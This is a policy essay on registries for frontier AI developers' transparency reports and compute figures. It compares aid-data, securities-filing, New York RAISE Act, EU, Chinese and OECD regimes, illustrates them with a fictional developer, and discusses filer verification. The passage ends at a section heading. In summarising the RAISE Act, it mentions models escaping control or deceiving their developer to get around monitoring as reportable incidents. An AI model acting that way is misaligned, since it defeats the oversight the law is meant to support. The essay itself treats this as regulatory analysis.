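# Registries for AI developers' safety and compute disclosures

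## How a registry of self-hosted files works

A registry is a central, regularly updated list of documents, or of the organisations that issue them, with a few facts about each entry. Governments run registries for companies, medicines, chemicals and nuclear material. In artificial intelligence, the natural candidates are the disclosures that developers make about their largest models. One is the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it deploys a model. Another is the figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so lawmakers use compute to decide which models their rules cover.

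Developers publish their safety reports on their own websites. When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, it will require a developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a transparency report on its website, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A reader who wants the current safety report and compute figure for each of the largest models therefore has to know which companies to check, find the right page on each site and work out whether the newest document there is the current one. If the compute figure is in a different filing, the reader has to search for that too. A reader who finds no report can't tell whether none exists or they missed it.

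Foreign aid researchers know how much work it takes to check what each organisation has published. *Collecting data for the 2014 Aid Transparency Index* (2014) describes how Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for open aid data, surveyed what 68 large donors published. For each donor, the process ended with an outside review and a round of corrections. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than aid donors, so a patient person could search for their disclosures by hand once. It is harder to repeat the search every time a company releases or revises a model, and to know when a revision has happened.

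### From a company's website to a searchable store

A fictional developer, Alder, trains a model called Alder-3 with 3×10^26 operations. It then trains the finished model for a further 0.5×10^26 operations to make Alder-3 Pro and, separately, for a further 0.2×10^26 to make Alder-3 Code. Alder-3's training compute is three times the RAISE Act's threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 operations according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. In a registry of self-hosted files, Alder's disclosures would reach the reader in five steps.

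1. Alder puts a file about each model on its own website.
2. Alder logs in to the registry and enters the address of each file, with a few facts about it, such as who published it and which model it covers.
3. A harvester, a program that visits every address in the registry, downloads the files.
4. A validator checks that each file has the required form and fields and doesn't contradict itself. It does not check whether the contents are true.
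5. A searchable store loads the files that pass, and serves them to readers and to other programs.

If Alder corrects the compute figure for Alder-3, it saves the new file at the old address, and the harvester collects it on the next round. Nobody has to file anything again. But Alder can also replace a file without announcing it, and a registry that stored only the address would have no record of the change.

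The first three steps work for any file, including a long PDF of prose. The last two work only if the files share a format, because a program could not otherwise extract the compute figure from each one. A registry of PDFs would still show where each document is, which would solve most of the opening problem, but it could not compile the figures in a table. It also could not list a document that a developer never registered.

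### Seventeen years of practice in foreign aid

The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) has long used this design. Donors, developing-country governments and civil society groups launched it in Accra in September 2008 to make information on aid spending easier to find, use and compare. Britain's aid department published the first data in January 2011, and a month later the members agreed the first version of the IATI Standard, the common format and rules for the files. IATI's chronology records the hundredth publisher in February 2013, the thousandth by May 2019 and 1,500 by October 2022. Some of that growth was compulsory, because by 2018 the British, Dutch and Belgian governments all required organisations that receive their aid to report. IATI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 1,754 organisations at the end of 2025, with data on 921,464 activities and 3.9 trillion dollars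 of spending. IATI's *Dashboard Home* (2026) shows 2,083 reporting organisations on 12 August 2026 but slightly fewer activities, so the larger number probably includes organisations that have registered but not yet published any data.

IATI's registry stores links and leaves the data with the publishers; IATI likens it to a library's card system. *Implementing IATI* (2010), the design paper by Development Initiatives, a non-profit that also helped run the initiative's secretariat, gives the reasons. Donors at the time reported to the OECD's aid statisticians, to more than fifty databases kept by recipient governments, and to anyone else who asked. A finance ministry, a village council and a researcher each wanted the same facts selected and arranged differently. The paper argued that no single database would suit them all and that no donor could serve each of them separately, so donors should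 publish once, in a common format, and let others build services that use the data. Publish What You Fund's *IATI FAQs*, from about the same time, adds the political reason that the initiative should not force anyone to use someone else's database. A large central database would also have needed staff to build it and verify its contents, and donors would have had one more form to fill in.

The current system follows the five steps closely. Publishers manage the addresses of their files through a login service, IATI Account, which replaced the old registry software in December 2025. According to IATI's guidance for software developers, the central store behind it holds descriptions of organisations and datasets. A harvester called the Bulk Data Service runs continuously and keeps a copy of every registered dataset. IATI says a change on a publisher's website can show up within an hour but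 may take a day. Every downloaded file goes to the Validator. The Datastore takes in the contents of files without critical errors, and people can search it through a website or query it directly from programs. A public Dashboard publishes statistics on the whole collection.

IATI's system is now considerably more centralized than its founders intended. The 2010 paper describes a registry that only links to files and keeps no copies, leaving outside parties to gather the data. IATI now gathers, copies, checks and serves the data itself, and its Datastore looks much like the big central database the founders declined to build. But donors still hold the original files, so anyone who dislikes the Datastore can build another from them. For AI disclosures, I think this suggests that a registry of links alone is unlikely to be enough, and that whoever plans a registry should budget from the start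 for collecting and storing the files.

### Two other ways to do it

The obvious alternative is central deposit, in which the organisation submits the file and the registry stores and serves it. The standard example is EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) system where companies file the documents that securities law requires and investors read them. The SEC's *About EDGAR* reports about 4,700 filings a day and some 40,000 new filers a year. Transparency reports for frontier models will number a tiny fraction of that, so volume is no argument against central deposit in AI.

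A third option is a list of filers that records who must disclose and how to reach them, but leaves out the documents. The closest example in AI is the disclosure statement that large developers must file under New York's RAISE Act. According to the text on the New York State Senate website, the statement must give the developer's identity and trading names, its principal address and its offices in the state, and, if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, everyone who owns five per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. In Alder's case, the statement would give the reader a name, some addresses and perhaps a list of shareholders, but would not lead them to the report on Alder-3.

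| | Self-hosting with a registry | Central deposit | Bare list of filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the file | The developer. The registry has the address and perhaps a harvested copy. | The registry | The developer |
| Who can change it | The developer, at any time and without notice | The registry's operator. The developer can only send a new version. | The developer, at any time and without notice |
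| What fails if the developer's site goes offline | The original is out of reach. The entry survives, and so does the last copy if the registry keeps one. | Nothing | The file is out of reach, and the list has neither a copy nor an address. |
| What fails if the registry goes offline | Search. The files stay up on the developers' sites. | Access to every file in the registry at once | Only the list |

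Hosts sometimes go offline or fail to respond. On 12 August 2026, IATI's harvester could not download 741 of about 13,000 datasets. IATI had counted 896 failures six days earlier, but the two figures seem to come from separate working copies of the Dashboard, so software differences may explain some of the gap. In April 2024, IATI counted 766 failures among roughly 10,000 files. Several hundred failures at a time therefore seem normal for a system this size. Many IATI publishers are small organisations, and a large AI company should have better uptime. But a company can also take a page down on purpose or lose it in a website redesign, and the harvester would record the same error.

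The founders' case against a central database is weaker than their paper makes it look. They scored five options against ten criteria that they drew up themselves, and their own proposal got a "yes" on nine and a "partially" on the tenth. Some of the central database's low marks are also hard to defend as features of the design. It gets a "no" for being free and legally open, but EDGAR shows that a deposit system can serve the public on a very large scale. The founders' point about duplicate reporting does hold up, since a donor that reports to fifty databases gains a lot from publishing once. An AI developer gains less because it has fewer bodies to report to, at least for now.

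Self-hosting has a different advantage in AI, one that the founders of the aid registry didn't need to argue for. If the law already requires a developer to publish its report on its own website, the developer only has to enter the report's address in the registry. Under central deposit, it would have to maintain a second official version, and someone would have to decide which version counts when the two differ. I find this the better of the two arguments, though it only applies to documents that are already public.

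A registry can also be combined with a bare list of every developer above the threshold. Comparing the two would reveal which developers ought to have filed but didn't, which neither can show alone. If Alder were on the list but had no entry in the registry, readers would know that its report was missing.

### What the proposals for AI model registries would collect

The best-known proposals for AI registries use central databases. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) called on governments to register models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods and data, and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the model itself and the training files. Deploying an unregistered model or buying its services would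 be illegal. The ban on buying is important because it would give every business customer a reason to ask for proof of registration.

A longer design followed a year later. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a report that Hadfield co-wrote, proposed national databases under direct government control, with registration before a model reaches the public. A model would qualify if it passed any one of several thresholds:

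- 10^26 operations of training compute;
- 10^14 tokens (chunks of text or other data) of training data;
- 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- 10^23 operations, if the training data came mainly from a dangerous field such as biological sequences or cyber-attacks, or if the model had demonstrably made work in such a field easier.

The developer would then report its identity, the model's size, how much of the model is open to the public, and the compute used for training, retraining and post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a product). The entry would also cover the source and amount of the data, an outline of the architecture, the hardware, the security around the model, the results of the developer's own evaluations, the model's functions, and the monitoring after release. The developer would confirm or correct the whole entry twice a year.

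Registration just before deployment is a compromise. McKernon and colleagues concede that earlier registration would give regulators more warning, but a developer in mid-project can't yet state how much compute the fine-tuning will take. They also worry, as IATI's founders did, about companies having to file much the same facts in several places. They propose that countries align their forms and recognise each other's registrations, whereas IATI's solution was one public file that everybody reads.

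The two camps differ mainly because of secrecy. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with the then-draft EU AI Act, which would have put model details in a public database. They wanted governments to keep commercial details confidential. McKernon and colleagues likewise ask for a registry that is "pragmatically confidential and secure". A file at a public web address cannot keep a trade secret, so self-hosting is unsuitable for confidential facts. Nothing in either proposal counts against self-hosting transparency reports, which developers publish anyway. Training compute falls between these cases because some developers might publish the figure while others might treat it as sensitive.

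The choice of rule can greatly affect how much a reader learns about Alder's models. Alder-3 clearly needs a full entry under the 2024 proposal. McKernon and colleagues propose a "model family" rule for its derivatives, to spare developers a new submission for every variant. A new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds the family's best by some margin, for which they suggest 20 per cent, in size, total compute, training data or dangerous capabilities. Alder-3 Pro brings the total compute to 3.5×10^26, about 17 per cent above Alder-3, and Alder-3 Code brings it to 3.2×10^26, about 7 per cent above. If neither exceeds the margin on another measure, Alder reports only their names. The capability measure is the one most likely to catch a specialised model like Alder-3 Code, but McKernon and colleagues admitted that reliable tests for it did not yet exist when they wrote. Under the 2023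 plan, all three models might have full records, but readers would see only the compute figures that the government chose to release.

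## What the law requires AI developers to publish and file

The 2023 and 2024 proposals for AI model registries would have sent developers' information to a government office. The American state laws that followed have developers publish their main safety documents on their own websites and file incident reports and a few other documents confidentially with the state. New York also requires the largest developers to register and must publish a list of those that do, so it is the best example of how much of a registry already exists. The European Union and China rely more on filings with a regulator.

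### Who the RAISE Act covers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's text on the New York State Senate website covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

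Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside both groups, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the company is based. Academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt.

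If Alder, the fictional developer of Alder-3, earned two billion dollars last year, it must meet every duty in the Act. A start-up that trained an equally large model with investors' money, and has sold very little, must still publish a short transparency report and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or register.

### What goes on the developer's website

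A large developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework that sets out its rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

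The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) before release. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within thirty days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

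The transparency report covers a single model and is due no later than the model's deployment. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and output types it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card or model card that contains all this is enough, and the Act does not prescribe a file format.

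The Act doesn't require transparency reports to state training compute. A reader of Alder's report would learn which languages Alder-3 supports and could infer that its training took more than 10^26 operations, but Alder wouldn't have to disclose that the actual figure was 3×10^26. The required contents of the disclosure statement that Alder files with the state don't include compute either. A registry could therefore collect transparency reports from every developer the Act covers and still have almost no compute figures, unless developers volunteered them or another rule required them.

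The Act also leaves developers fairly free to decide when a new version is "substantially modified" and so needs a report, though each developer's framework must explain how it decides. McKernon and colleagues would have set a common margin, but in New York Alder writes its own test. It could conclude that Alder-3 Pro needs a report and that Alder-3 Code, which had less extra training, doesn't. Another developer could set a higher threshold and publish no reports for similar versions. The public can still read each developer's test, so a registry could store it alongside the reports to show why a version has no entry of its own.

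A developer may black out parts of these documents for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

### What developers file with the state

The filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. The most urgent are reports of critical safety incidents, which every frontier developer must send within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer can't wait for its own investigation to finish before reporting, but it can amend the report later.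 The reporting form must cover the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. If someone stole the weights of Alder-3 and did nothing with them, Alder would not have to report the theft under that heading. Deception by a model counts even if nobody is hurt, if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

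If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer must still file the 72-hour report with the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT. If DIGIT decides that a federal reporting rule is at least roughly as strict as the Act's, a developer can follow the federal rule instead and send New York a copy of each report.

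Large developers must also give DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer and the office agree on another reasonable schedule. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the Department's guidance sets the deadline at thirty days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. The public won't be able to get these summaries or the incident reports through New York's public-records law. Most of the information the public does get will come from an annual report that DIGIT must produce from January 2028, with anonymised totals for incidents. Under the Act, that report goes to the governor and leading legislators, while WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes it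 as public.

Large developers register by filing a disclosure statement, which must give their names, addresses and current owners. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as codified on Public.Law, also requires a closely held company to list everyone who held five per cent or more in the past five years. A company with a publicly traded parent only has to name owners of fifty per cent or more. Each developer must also name three people whom officials can contact. The statement does not have to describe or even name the developer's models.

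### How close New York's portal comes to a registry

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). They must set up access, confirm that the person filing has authority to act for the company, and submit the disclosure statement.

DIGIT must then maintain and publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The Act excludes the three contacts from the published list, but nothing else. The legislature would hardly have needed to exclude them if it had expected the list to contain only the developers' names, so DIGIT could probably publish trading names and ownership too.

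The duties in the Act alone will give New York only a list of filers. The Act doesn't require developers to send DIGIT the addresses of their reports, or require DIGIT to publish them. The accounts of the portal in EconoTimes and the National Law Review describe registration and reporting but don't mention links to safety documents. DIGIT could still choose to add links to the developers' reports, which would make the list much closer to a registry of self-hosted files, but we won't know whether it has until the list is published.

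DIGIT could easily add the missing part, perhaps without new legislation. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", in a form that the office prescribes. That wording seems broad enough to let the office add a field for the address of the developer's framework and transparency reports. A developer could object that the office can't use a form to lengthen the Act's list of what the statement must identify, but the Act separately authorises the office to make rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including having developers send in their frameworks. It would also be odd for a company to object to giving the address of a page that it must already make conspicuous to the public.

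The form should ask for the address of one page that lists all of a developer's reports. If it held a separate address for each report, Alder might have to renew its disclosure statement every time it released a model, or the list might go out of date between renewals. With a single index page, Alder would add a line to that page and the state's link would still work.

The state will probably need such a set of addresses itself. Alongside the portal, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes these as "submitted by companies", but the Act requires companies only to publish their frameworks and lets DIGIT consider requiring submission. Unless DIGIT adopts that requirement, someone there or at the centre will have to find each framework on the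 web and notice when it changes. A public registry would let everyone else find the frameworks and follow changes to them too.

Even with perfect links, the list would be incomplete because only large developers register. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue has to publish a transparency report but wouldn't appear on the list. Anyone comparing the list with the published reports could therefore identify large companies that had published nothing, but not small ones.

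### Penalties and who enforces them

New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The court can impose a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Private parties can't sue under the Act. The Act's penalty section covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for breaching the start-up's duty to publish a report.

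Failure to register has a separate penalty. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it goes without a required statement or leaves false information uncorrected. Over a full year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that has to register. The fine is in addition to any other liability, and the Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. It is less clear how the state would enforce that ban. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain what would happen to companies that don't register.

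On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the unit was still hiring at that point. A registry would help a small new team, because a missing transparency report is one of the easiest violations to detect with a complete list of models and a link to each report.

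### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the same frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports as New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so Alder could satisfy both states by publishing one set of documents on its site. The main differences are in what Alder sends to officials. California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life, while New York's usual deadline is three days. Developers send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of risk from internal use. California's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars per violation. SB 53 doesn't require a disclosure statement like New York's, so there is no official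 list of the developers it covers.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Crowell & Moring calls the three laws combined a de facto national standard.

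That description fits the public documents better than the confidential filings. One framework on one website can serve readers in every state, which is the benefit that IATI's founders wanted from publishing once. But if Alder had a serious incident in 2027, it would have to report to New York within three days and to California within fifteen days, and Illinois would have its own procedure. Posting the report on Alder's website wouldn't help, because these reports are confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange them over a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This closed central system could exist alongside an open registry of links without much conflict.

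### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm across the Union, if training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of New York's. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan training runs of this size well in advance, so Alder would probably have to notify the Commission while Alder-3 was still in training. Someone reading New York's disclosures would learn of the model only when Alder deployed it. The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

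In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request it. The public gets a summary of the training data but has no right to the compute figure. New York's Act does not expressly require developers to disclose training compute.

A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the safety duties. A developer that signs it gives the AI Office its safety framework and a model report, normally before the model goes on the EU market. The report describes the model, its systemic risks and the measures the developer has taken against them. Signatories also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm. They need to publish summaries of their frameworks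 and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office might therefore hold the fullest safety report on Alder-3, while Alder's website carried a much shorter version written mainly to comply with American law.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. This list would be more useful to a registry than New York's in one respect, because it would name models rather than just companies. The Commission had not published a list when the duties began in August 2025, and it's unclear whether it has since. The Act as adopted lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026, up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with two billion dollars in revenue, the maximum fine would be 60 million dollars, far more than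 any penalty in the New York Act.

### China's filing numbers

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of training compute. A provider must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching its service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. Later rules extended filing to generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of accepted filings, and it counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024. Fines for ignoring the 2022 filing rules are small, at most 100,000 yuan, but the regulator can also order a service to stop updating its content.

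The filing number is the part most relevant to registry design. A provider must display its number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public information about the filing. A reader can therefore go from the company's page to the official entry, whereas a registry of self-hosted files takes readers from the entry to the company's page. A registry could require links in both directions. Alder's report could carry the registry's number for Alder-3, and the registry's entry could link back to the report, so that a reader could detect a page falsely claiming to be registered.

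China's public lists, though, contain little safety information. They show that a named service has been through the process, but the self-assessment stays with the regulator. The entries describe services, several of which may run on the same model.

### A voluntary international site and a lapsed federal rule

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, runs a public reporting site for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Developers answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. It began accepting reports in February 2025 and published the first set, from about twenty organisations, that April.

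This is central deposit on a small scale, and the common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare than separate system cards would. But the answers are about whole organisations, so Alder could describe its testing policy without reporting any results for Alder-3. Taking part is voluntary and there's no penalty for staying out, so a missing company may simply have chosen not to join.

The United States government came closest to collecting compute information from American developers under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing models above a compute threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security, who held the model weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was initially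 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to disclose relevant activity planned for the next six months, so officials would have learned of some models before training started. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The public would not have seen the reports anyway, because they were confidential. New York and California adopted the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in their own laws, where it mainly determines which developers must publish documents.

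### The regimes compared

| Regime | On the developer's website | Filed with a public body | Public list | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Transparency reports; frameworks from large developers | Disclosure statements and internal-use summaries from large developers; incident reports from all | Large developers that have filed | Register by 1 January 2027; incidents in 72 hours; summaries quarterly |
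| California, SB 53 | The same documents as New York | Incident reports; internal-use summaries from large developers | None | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requirements similar to California's | Incident reports | None reported | In force from the start of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training data; safety summaries where necessary | Notification, model report, and technical documentation on request | Models with systemic risk, once published | Notify within two weeks; incidents in 2 to 15 days |
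| China, algorithm filing | Filing number and link | Service details and self-assessment | Accepted filings | File within ten working days of launch |
| OECD, Hiroshima Process | Nothing required | Voluntary questionnaire | Participants, with their answers | None binding |
| US federal, 2023 order | Nothing required | Training plans, security, test results and computing clusters | None | Quarterly under the proposed rule; order revoked January 2025 |

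New York has documents on developers' own websites and a list of the companies that should publish them, but nobody is required to link the two. California has the documents but no list, and the same appears to be true of Illinois. The EU has a closed deposit system with access to compute figures, and a duty to list models. China has a working public list with official numbers and links from providers' sites. The OECD has a public collection of comparable answers but can't require anyone to contribute. The US federal scheme was a confidential deposit system, and the order behind it is no longer in force. None of these regimes provides for a program that visits developers' websites and copies each report, so whoever builds a registry would have to supply one, even in New York.

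## Proving that a filing comes from the developer

A harvester copies whatever it finds at the addresses in a registry, so the registry must verify that the real developer supplied them. Otherwise a stranger could open an account in Alder's name and register a page with a false safety report. The registry must check that the person logging in is who they claim to be (identity), that they may act for Alder (authority), and that the file is the one Alder decided to publish (approval).

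Getting one of these right doesn't guarantee the others. An Alder employee could prove her identity with a passport but have no permission to file, and a colleague with permission could register the wrong draft by mistake. New York's portal asks developers to confirm that the person filing is authorized to act for them, but the safety reports are on the developers' own sites, outside the portal.

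### IATI's accounts and permissions

IATI rebuilt its login system in December 2025, when IATI Account replaced the old registry. A new user signs up with an email address and confirms it with a six-digit code that IATI emails them (IATI 2026). This proves only that the user can read mail sent to that address. IATI's manual doesn't mention a code at later sign-ins or any check of identity papers, so anyone who takes over the mailbox could probably reset the password and get into the account.

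The same login works for IATI Publisher and AidStream, two tools that help organisations produce their files. An identity service that only handles logins provides this single sign-on. When a user signs in through a publishing tool, the service issues a short-lived access token, which the tool must present whenever it changes a record. According to IATI, the token doesn't list the user's organisations. A separate system looks those up, so an organisation can remove someone's permissions without touching their login. An AI registry would do well to keep logins and permissions separate in the same way.

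Each user has a permission level for each organisation. A contributor can add files and edit the facts about them. An editor can also delete files and update the organisation's details. An admin can also approve new users, set their levels and decide which files the public can see. When someone asks to join an existing organisation, every admin gets an email and one of them has to approve the request.

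A new organisation has no admin yet, so IATI's support staff approve its registration. They check its identifier and make sure it isn't already registered. The manual doesn't describe any check that the applicant works there, so unless IATI does more, a stranger who knew the identifier of a charity that had never joined could register it and become its first admin.

Many organisations publish through outside software, which its maker must first register with IATI's secretariat. The software can't create new organisations. A publisher can let the maker's staff edit its records, which is useful for a small charity. But IATI records those edits as the publisher's own, and it doesn't plan to show publishers the names of the staff who can make them. If Alder used such software, it might not be able to tell which of the maker's employees had changed an address. IATI's secretariat staff also have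 full access to every organisation's records, so a registry needs to protect its own staff accounts at least as well as the publishers'.

IATI Account does little to confirm that a publisher approved a file. The publisher enters the file's web address, and the manual doesn't mention any check of who controls the website or whether the file has changed since then. That may be enough for aid data, but the risk is greater when people make financial trades based on what they read.

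### The false bid for Avon

On 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners filed an offer on EDGAR to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share. That was 181 per cent above the market price, according to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*. Courthouse News, citing the SEC's complaint, reported that Avon's shares rose about 20 per cent during the day and trading volume about 448 per cent. About an hour and a half after the filing appeared, Avon announced that it had received no offer and couldn't verify that PTG existed.

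The SEC (2015) alleged that Nedko Nedev, a Bulgarian trader, had sold almost half of the Avon contracts in his account at the inflated prices, gaining only $4,879. Three weeks after the filing, a court froze two brokerage accounts that held about $2 million.

PTG made its filing about Avon from its own account, without stealing Avon's login. Fortune's *SEC enables Avon stock scam and doesn't seem to care* (2015) explained that Avon needed private codes to make its own filings, but an outsider could use just their own username and password, which the SEC did not verify, to file a document that appeared under Avon's ticker symbol. EDGAR has to allow outside filings because genuine bidders must file documents about companies they don't control. The SEC later dropped PTG from the case as a fictitious entity, and the court granted a default judgment against Nedev.

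According to Courthouse News, the SEC linked the Avon filing to a false bid for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in 2012, but that bid raised the share price by only 4.6 per cent and Nedev didn't sell. In November 2016, a sham company filed an offer for Fitbit, and a trader allegedly made about $3,100 from it, according to the SEC's *Robert W. Murray*. The scheme that allegedly moved a share price most, by 32 per cent in 2014, used a false press release and no EDGAR filing. A registry can't stop people from publishing false documents elsewhere, but it can give readers a reliable place to check them.

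### What EDGAR Next changed

Companies used to share one set of EDGAR codes among their staff and contractors. The SEC had no systematic way to tell who had made a filing or who still had the codes. The EDGAR Next reform, compulsory since September 2025, gives each person a separate login. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) sets out the main controls:

- Everyone who files signs in through Login.gov, the US government's login service, with a password and a second factor such as a security key or a code sent to a phone.
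- A company must have at least two account administrators, who decide who may file for it and can remove people. Each administrator can act alone.
- Once a year, an administrator must confirm that everyone on the company's list still has its authority.
- A new filer submits an application that an authorised person has signed before a notary, and SEC staff review it. If the filer wants an outsider as its administrator, it must also supply a notarised power of attorney.

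The notarised application, which the SEC already required before the reform, remains the strongest check on identity because Login.gov doesn't ask EDGAR users for identity papers. They need only an email address, a password and a second factor, so a login shows that the same person has returned, but not who that person is. People can also share their logins, as the SEC conceded, though it would still know whose login they had used. Software can also file directly, using its own digital passes. XBRL US, a standards group, warned that a thief could use stolen passes for 30 days.

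These controls should protect a real company's account fairly well, but they do less against an invented company with somebody willing to sign for it. In August 2026 the SEC charged 38 entities over false statements in filings as investment advisers. STL.News' *SEC Charges 38 Firms Over Alleged False Filings* (2026) describes offices where the firms had no presence, phone numbers that belonged to unrelated businesses, and auditors that regulators couldn't find in any public register. Two months later the SEC charged two more entities, which had allegedly raised over $130 million from tens of thousands of investors. They had presented their false filings as proof of the SEC's approval, according to Newsfile's *Two Entities Charged in $130 Million Fraud Scheme* (2026).

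Adviser filings go through a different system from EDGAR, so most of these cases don't show how well EDGAR Next works. An AI registry could still face the same problem, because a sham developer could show its entry to customers or investors as a seal of approval. Each entry should therefore state which checks the registry made and which it didn't.

### Checking who controls the website

Because Alder keeps its reports on its own site, a registry can test whether the person registering them controls that site. The registry gives that person a random code to put in a file at a set place on the site, or in the domain's DNS records, the public settings that direct visitors to the right server. It then checks that the code is there. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for secure websites, use much the same test before they issue a certificate.

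A match proves that the applicant controlled the site or its DNS settings at that moment, but not that the domain belongs to Alder the AI developer, because a fraudster can buy a similar name and pass the same test. An attacker can defeat the check on Alder's real domain only by stealing access to the web server or to the account that manages the DNS records. A registry should prefer the DNS version because fewer employees can usually change DNS records than the website.

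After a break-in, Alder regains control of the domain and changes its passwords, and the registry cancels the old proof and issues a new code, with no key to revoke. The registry should also repeat the test periodically, because Alder could sell the domain or let it expire, and the registry would otherwise treat the next owner as Alder.

### Signing the file

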